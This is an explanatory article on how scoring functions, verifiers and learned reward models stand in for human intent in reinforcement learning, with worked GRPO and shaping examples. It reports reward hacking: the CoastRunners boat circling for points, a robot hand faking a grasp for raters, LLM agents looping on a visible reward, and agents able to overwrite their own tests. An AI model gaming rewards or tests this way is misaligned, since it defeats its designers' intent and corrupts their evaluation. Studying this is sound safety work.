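# Scoring functions and verifiers as stand-ins for human intent, and what to check before trusting a reward signal

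## How a scoring function stands in for what people want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer open-ended questions. The score comes from a scoring function, which is a formula, a program or another model that the developers choose before training begins. The training algorithm takes only the score as input, so any difference between what scores well and what the developers wanted can show up in the trained model's behaviour.

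The model being trained is called the *policy*. It maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. An *example* is one training task plus whatever is needed to score it, such as a question and its reference answer. A *completion* is what the policy produces for an example, which can be anything from a single number to a long series of actions on a computer. The scoring function, written score(example, completion), takes an example and a completion and returns a number.

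Working toolkits use nearly this form. In OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to part of a training service the company is winding down, the user writes a Python function, `grade(sample, item)`, that takes the model's output and a row of the dataset and returns a single number. In Verifiers' *Reward Functions*, the documentation of an open-source training library, the function receives the prompt, the completion and the reference answer as named arguments. Anything the designers cared about but did not put into the data or the code has no effect on the score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains how the service uses the scores. It draws several completions for each prompt, grades them and shifts the model's weights towards the better-scoring ones, until the model optimises for "your grader's understanding of quality".

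### A scorer for one maths question

Suppose the question is the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the reference answer is "1/2", and the instructions tell the policy to put its final answer in a box. A scorer can be this short:

```python
def score(example, completion):
    answer = last_boxed_text(completion)
    if answer is None:
        return 0
    same = normalise(answer) == normalise(example["reference"])
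    return 1 if same else 0
```

The function extracts the final answer, normalises it (for example, by deleting spaces and dollar signs) and compares it with the reference. A scoring function that checks whether a completion is correct, usually returning 0 or 1, is called a *verifier*. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes answer checkers in the same three steps and points out that each step is a design decision that can fail in its own way.

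PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* contains a scorer for competition mathematics that compares the text between two answer tags with the boxed answer in a worked solution. If a separate library, math-verify, is installed, the comparison is symbolic. If the library is missing or raises an error, the code deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and a few typesetting commands, then tests whether the two strings are identical. This fallback does not match "0.5" with "1/2", so the completion gets 0.1, the credit for a wrong answer in the right tags, instead of 1. It also treats "1,2" and "12" as equal because it deletes commas. The same completion can therefore get different rewards depending on whether math-verify is installed.

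Programs like these are one of four broad kinds of scorer.

- A hand-written formula computes the reward from something measurable. TRL, another training library, has one for length: with a limit of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a margin of 20, a completion of up to 80 tokens loses nothing, one of 90 loses half a point, and one above 100 loses a full point.
- A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people prefer.
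- A program tests the completion against something definite. For code, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the common rule as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, with partial credit as a variant.
- A judge is a language model that reads the completion and scores it, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Developers combine rule-based and model-based scoring. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes using rules for questions with a checkable answer and a model-based scorer for free-form answers and creative writing.

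### The chain from intent to reward

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between what a designer wants a system to do, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. For a language model, the proxy objective is a chain of steps, and each step can lose part of what the designer wants.

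The designer first turns an intent into a task statement. For example, "reason well about probability" becomes "give the final answer to this question". This task no longer requires good reasoning, since a completion can reach the correct answer of 1/2 through a bad argument or a guess. OpenAI therefore advises its users to choose tasks that a lucky guess cannot solve, and to check that qualified experts, working separately from the same information, reach the same answers. If the experts disagree, it is hard to say what intent the score should track.

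The reference answer, test suite or rubric comes next, and it has to stand for every acceptable completion. If a question has two valid answers and the dataset includes only one, some correct completions will get no reward. A test suite omits the inputs its writer did not think of. When TRL's accuracy scorer cannot parse the reference, it returns no value, which avoids a wrong verdict but makes the trainer leave that question out of training.

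Extraction then picks out the part of the completion to score. One TRL scorer uses only the text after the marker that closes the model's reasoning and returns 0 if the marker is missing, even when the correct answer appears in a box earlier in the completion. Extraction can also be too loose. A sample function in the Verifiers library, named "exact match", returns 1 whenever the reference string occurs anywhere in the completion. With a reference of 12, it would reward "the answer is 312", "it cannot be 12" and a list of all the numbers from 1 to 100.

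The checker has to determine whether two answers are the same. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several checkers and found that a strict script rejected a boxed "f(x) = 2x" when the reference was f(x) = 2x, while two other programs and a language-model judge accepted it. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers. Two configurations of math-verify accepted a typeset one-half but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. Another checker allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 for 10,000, although it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was a smaller number. A checker may also crash. OpenAI's service scores a crash in a Python grader as 0, so training treats the grader's failure as a wrong answer.

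Few training runs rely on a single score, so developers also have to choose weights and penalties. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a first model whose reward adds an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. The second model's reward also includes the share of words in its reasoning that belong to the target language, because the first model had mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's experiments found that this language term slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because it made the text more readable, which is a decision about intent even though the code shows it only as another term in a sum.

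Adding reward components into a single score hides which of them the model earned. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security, and half the reward depends on the verdict (yes, no or needs review) and half on the explanation. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation earns 0.5, the same as a right verdict with a worthless explanation. The weights also don't reliably set priorities. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when one reward component is much easier to earn than another, the policy often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. Granting the easy reward only after the hard one had passed a threshold worked better than giving the hard one a larger weight.

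### The group-relative update

After all this the training algorithm transforms the reward once more. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares completions for the same question with one another. The policy produces a group of G completions with rewards r_1 to r_G. Each completion then gets an *advantage*, which determines the direction and strength of the push that training gives to its probability:

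```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

In the basic version, every token of a completion receives the same advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 completions, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The example is the coin question again, with the reference "1/2" and a checker that compares strings. Two of the four completions are right, but the checker accepts only one of them.

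| Final answer | Right? | Reward from string checker | Advantage | Reward if scored correctly | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 1/3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/4 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the accepted completion gets 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and the others get −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. This standard deviation uses the group size as its divisor. Some implementations use one less, which changes the values to +1.5 and −0.5 but not their signs. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

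The completion that ends in "0.5" gets the same score as the two wrong ones, so training makes all of its tokens less likely, including any sound derivation. The scoring error also affects the other completions in the group. Training reinforces the answer "1/2" more strongly than it would under correct scoring and discourages the wrong answers less. The model is therefore trained partly to write its answer as a fraction.

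Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small rewards. PyTorch's scorer, for example, gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right tags. If all four completions get a hard question wrong and only one uses the tags, the rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0), and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Using the tags is then reinforced as strongly as a correct answer was in the coin example. If all four completions had used the tags, the rewards would have been equal, every advantage would have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

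*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the general effect a difficulty bias, because dividing by each question's own standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's chance of getting the question right. The weight is 2 for a question the policy gets right half the time, about 3.3 for one it gets right one time in ten, and about 10 for one it gets right one time in a hundred. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, removes this bias by omitting the division.

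GRPO can also discard information about how many criteria a completion meets. Liu and colleagues consider two completions scored on two pass-or-fail criteria. If one completion fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributed loophole-finding behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. This holds for most of the chain. But the rewards of (0.1, 0, 0, 0) are a reason to look beyond the scoring function, because the designer assigned a small reward and the update made it large.

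### False positives, false negatives and where they come from

To judge whether a reward is wrong, we can compare it with the *intended reward*, the score that a perfect measurement of the designers' intent would give. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write this as r* in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. In the coin example, the intended reward for "0.5" is 1. A *false positive* is a completion that earns reward but fails the intent, such as 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. A *false negative* is a completion that meets the intent but gets no reward, such as "0.5" under the string checker.

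Errors also differ in their cause. A *verifier error* is a fault in applying the stated criterion, as when the program testing for "equal to one half" failed because of a full stop. A *specification error* is a fault in the criterion itself, and it remains even if the checker applies the criterion perfectly. For example, if the designers want valid reasoning but the criterion is a matching final answer, a right answer from flawed steps earns full reward. Either fault can produce false positives or false negatives, so the direction of an error doesn't show whether the checker or the criterion needs fixing.

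Some false positives are also easier for a policy to exploit than others. The 10,001 slip helps only a policy that is already very nearly right. But a policy can learn to list the numbers from 1 to 100 without doing any mathematics, and that list passes the loose "exact match" function on any question whose answer is in that range. The list is an *exploitable false positive*, meaning that the policy can learn to produce what triggers it. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for gaining reward in ways that do not serve the intent.

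Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter the training loop:

1. Reference labels that are wrong or incomplete, such as an answer key with a mistake in it.
2. Answer extraction and the configuration of the verifier, including which tags it looks for and which library it loads.
3. The checker, test suite or judge itself, as with the tolerance that let 10,001 through.
4. Access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its environment, for instance a coding agent with permission to overwrite the tests that score it.

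The last of these has no counterpart in the chain from intent to update. An agent that rewrites its own tests replaces a link in the chain, and inspecting the designers' original tests would not reveal the change. On the other hand, the four points do not cover the weighting of several reward components or the choice of task statement, which the survey treats separately as the choice of r* and as rubric misspecification.

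### Does one need to know where the reward comes from?

*DeepSeek-R1* says that reward "decides the direction of RL optimization". If so, it seems that someone who doesn't know where the reward comes from doesn't know what training is optimising. The examples so far lend this some support, since a reward of 1 looks the same in a training log whether the answer was right, fell within a tolerance, or merely contained the right digits somewhere.

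The claim is still open to challenge. A developer can compare the scorer's output with expert grades without tracing how the scores were produced. OpenAI recommends this comparison for detecting a model that has learned to exploit its grader, since such a model gets high scores from the grader but low ones from experts. The comparison can reveal a gap, although it does not show which link is faulty. Even a complete account of the reward may leave open what the model has learned. In the coin example, the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 would equally favour a policy that understands probability and one that has learned to prefer writing "1/2".

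## Hand-written rewards and what they left out, 1999 to 2017

Before developers trained language models this way, researchers used reinforcement learning mainly for games, simulations and robots, and wrote the rewards by hand. The reward there usually comes after every step, not once per completion. The *agent*, the policy acting in some environment, starts in a *state* such as a position on a map. It takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a reward. Training favours policies with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 1 late rewards count as much as early ones.

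### Bonuses for progress

An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. *Reward shaping* adds extra reward for steps that look helpful. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

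*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives +100, and γ is 1. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between positions, a step forward gives +2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net +1. The table shows the total reward for three routes from the first position.

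| Route | No bonus | +3 for each step forward | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple progress bonus, another detour always pays, so the agent does best by never finishing.

The last column uses a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is:

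```
F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

In the example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still earns 3 extra, but a step back now loses 3, so a detour earns no bonus overall.

The same cancellation happens along any path. For a path through states s₀, s₁, ..., s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to:

```
[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]
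    = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, or runs on until γ^T is negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. In the table, where the goal's potential is 9, the bonus adds 9 to every route's return.

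Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than a potential-based bonus or a positive linear rescaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, but a good choice is an estimate of the return still to come. For example, on a grid where a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that robotics has mostly used ordinary shaping rather than the potential-based kind. Some published rewards for self-driving cars have used ordinary shaping too. In the 2023 paper's tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only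 marginally, but they were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary bonuses.

The guarantee covers only the bonus. If the original reward is wrong, potential-based shaping faithfully preserves the wrong best policy.

### CoastRunners

The best-known case of a circling agent comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, though, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games.

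The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so anyone who watched only the score would have thought it raced very well.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The boat circled because it lost no points by returning to where it had been. Rewriting the points as differences of potentials would not have been enough, because a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, and the designers had not written a reward for finishing the race.

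Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the problem on a small grid, where a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. A separate performance measure, hidden from the agent, measures how far the boat has travelled around the track. The boat can earn as much reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow tile as by sailing around the track, even though it makes no progress.

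Language models can learn the same loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on the visible reward with GRPO. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both measures. Afterwards, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. Their results with a much larger model suggest a further cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training on the task, and its visible reward was only about 24. If the episodes were of similar length, laps earned hardly more visible reward than the loop, so finding them might not have changed what the smaller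 models learned.

OpenAI proposed three remedies for CoastRunners:

- The agent could learn from human demonstrations. Most people try to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would too.
- People could evaluate the agent's attempts. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.
- The agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, on the grounds that racing games usually reward finishing.

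They also described how inferring a reward function from other games could fail. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes are much higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high reward to situations that match no reasonable goal.

### What the reward leaves out

The CoastRunners agent exploited something its designers had rewarded, but a reward can also cause harm through what it omits. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They argue that a designer who leaves the vase out of the reward implicitly expresses indifference to it.

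Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 per step. The path through the vase takes five steps and the path around it takes six. The robot earns 5 if it breaks the vase and 4 if it goes around, so it breaks the vase to save one step, an example of a specification error.

The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real room also has sockets to short-circuit and walls to damage, and listing every such thing may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on changing the environment. A simple penalty for any departure from the initial state would lead the robot to resist changes that people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot carrying a heavy box, for example, may cause harm if it suddenly stops. They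 also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward, with a starting assumption that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

### True reward and observed reward

The same paper describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and could collect it by closing its eyes. Here the designers did think of cleanliness, but the robot's behaviour can spoil the measurement. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a formal account of such cases. Every state has a true reward, which corresponds to the intended reward, and the agent receives an observed reward:

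```
observed(s) = C_s(true(s))
```

C_s is the *corruption function* in state s, and in most states it leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_shower turns every true reward into 1. In CoastRunners, the function turns a true reward of about zero into a high one whenever the boat is in its loop. The definition covers both specification errors and verifier errors, including a badly chosen criterion, a broken sensor and an agent that hijacks its own reward.

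Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the true reward function. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. In one world, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.6 for baking. In the mirror world, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so the shower is worth 1 and baking 0.4, but a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must behave the same way in both. Its true returns over t steps in the two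 worlds always add up to t, so any increase in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other.

Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary, and limiting the number of corrupt states may still not be enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which only a few states are corrupt and the agent can move freely. Even an agent that uses observed reward purely as evidence of true reward does almost as badly as possible in these cases, because it settles on the state that looks best, which can be a corrupt one.

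In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn the shower's value only by standing in it, so it has no other reading to check the faulty sensor against. With *decoupled* feedback, the agent can also learn about a state from another state, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is valuable. The paper's smallest example has two states with true rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives corrupt readings.

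| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be the false one. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt. Two agreeing sources are enough here, but if they disagreed, the agent would need a third. In general, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since a majority of those must be right.

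This depends on the corruption coming from where the agent observes, not from what it observes. A short-circuit in the shower fits that assumption, but a human evaluator with a consistent bias does not. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every source makes. Everitt and colleagues say such cases probably need different assumptions.

They also tested an agent without extra sources, on a 25-cell grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard algorithm, Q-learning, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A *quantilising* agent, which picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold (here 0.8), also averaged 0.92 observed, but its true reward was 0.77. Randomising helps when good options far outnumber corrupt ones, and with only one good tile, the quantilising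 agent's true reward fell to 0.05.

The paper gives an early formal reason to ask where reward comes from, since two agents with the same observed reward can differ almost completely in true reward. For its positive result, it is enough to know that some readings are safe, or that errors are few and the sources fail separately, without a full history of every reward. Later proofs addressed the related question of which proxies a policy can hack at all.

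### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume, by contrast, that the designer's reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind. In their running example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it. Their robot instead infers which true rewards would have led Alice to write the one she did.

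The method describes each path by a list of features φ, such as the amount of dirt, grass and lava on it. A reward is a list of weights w, and the value of a path is w·φ, each feature times its weight, added up. Alice writes the weights w̃, while her true preferences are w*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths the robot takes when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The likelihood of Alice writing w̃ is then:

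```
P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)
```

Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her true preferences. The number β sets how skilled a designer she is. At β = 0 her choice carries no information, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best available rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

```
P(w* | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)] × P(w*)
```

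P(w*) is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward. Z(w*) adds up exp(β w*·φ̃) over all the rewards Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃, so that the likelihoods sum to 1.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero on every path there. The lava weight multiplies that zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z, which means a weight of −100 explains Alice's choice exactly as well as a weight of 0. If the prior treats the weights independently, the robot's belief about the lava weight doesn't change, while it becomes more certain about the weights on dirt and grass.

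This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Maximising the average reward over the possible weights would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Since rewards have no natural zero, they also needed a reference point to define "worst", and the average features from training worked best.

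They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest test, the robot had a feature for lava, and the new method avoided lava that the literal robot drove through. A second test imitated reward hacking with two sensors that always gave matching readings in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When her reward relied on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse because the classifier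 could label lava as the target.

The method requires knowing which environment the reward was written for and how an agent would behave there under any given reward. It also requires a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If colour values represented the terrain, a weighted sum of them would probably not capture what Alice wants, and the inference would fail.

The computation is also heavy, because Z(w*) ranges over all the rewards Alice might have written, and each requires solving a planning problem to find φ̃. The experiments therefore approximated Z, either with a finite sample of rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour under Alice's reward as if it were a set of human demonstrations. Planning takes little compute on a small grid, but for a language model, finding the behaviour that a single candidate reward produces could take a whole training run.

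Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. They also note that their model of designer error is simple and does not cover systematic bias.

They compare the two-sensor test to the racing game, where points and winning might be correlated when the designer writes the reward but not later. But OpenAI's boat circled in the same game it was trained in. If that game counts as the training environment, the method's central assumption wrongly makes the circling evidence that the designers wanted the boat to circle.

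## Reward models learned from human choices, and proofs about proxies, 2017 to 2022

Inverse reward design still needs someone to write a reward that works in training, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg but would struggle to define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Having people score every attempt would have taken too much human time, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict human judgements and used its predictions as the reward. People had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions.

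### From comparisons to scores

Christiano and colleagues had raters watch two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and pick the better one. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons much easier to make consistently. As the agent's behaviour changed, raters compared new clips, and the reward model trained on the growing set of comparisons.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

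```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss on each comparison:

```
loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)
```

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, which implies a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

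Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, so a learned reward of 2 has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. This assumption reduces the loss from one careless click on a pair ten points apart from 10 to about 3.

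On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' real rewards. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip. Developers still use reward models of this kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses one as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the response.

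However, people need to keep comparing new clips as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent began behaving in ways that the early clips did not cover.

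### The hand in front of the camera

The OpenAI post also describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The hand moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Raters, who saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth, preferred clips that looked like a grasp. The reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy learned to earn reward by producing the appearance of a grasp.

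The fake grasp is an exploitable false positive, and even a reward model that predicted every rater's choice perfectly would have rewarded it. A majority vote among raters watching the same video would not have caught it. Fresh comparisons, which would have exposed the endless rally in Pong, would have reinforced the error here. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth. Rewards based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which the company later used for ChatGPT, are open to the same kind of error.

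### How far a policy can push a reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have had to make a huge number of comparisons, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

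They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it has a formula:

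```
KL = log n − (n − 1)/n
```

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

```
best-of-n:                R(d) = d(α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d(α − β log d)
```

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), although Gao and colleagues note that the formula for this curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

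They chose the formulas by trying different forms on their data, so a good fit could have been luck. But they settled on the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher for larger proxies, because β fell smoothly as proxies grew while one value of α fitted every size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score.

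Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

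Noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, because half of their apparent advantage is noise. This makes the gain smaller than it looks but cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

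Fresh labels should then help, as they did in Pong. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is:

```
k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)
```

The gain over a single stage is βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve and did not test it.

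### What later work confirmed and changed

The curve carried over to methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the curve's general shape than for the formula's logarithmic term.

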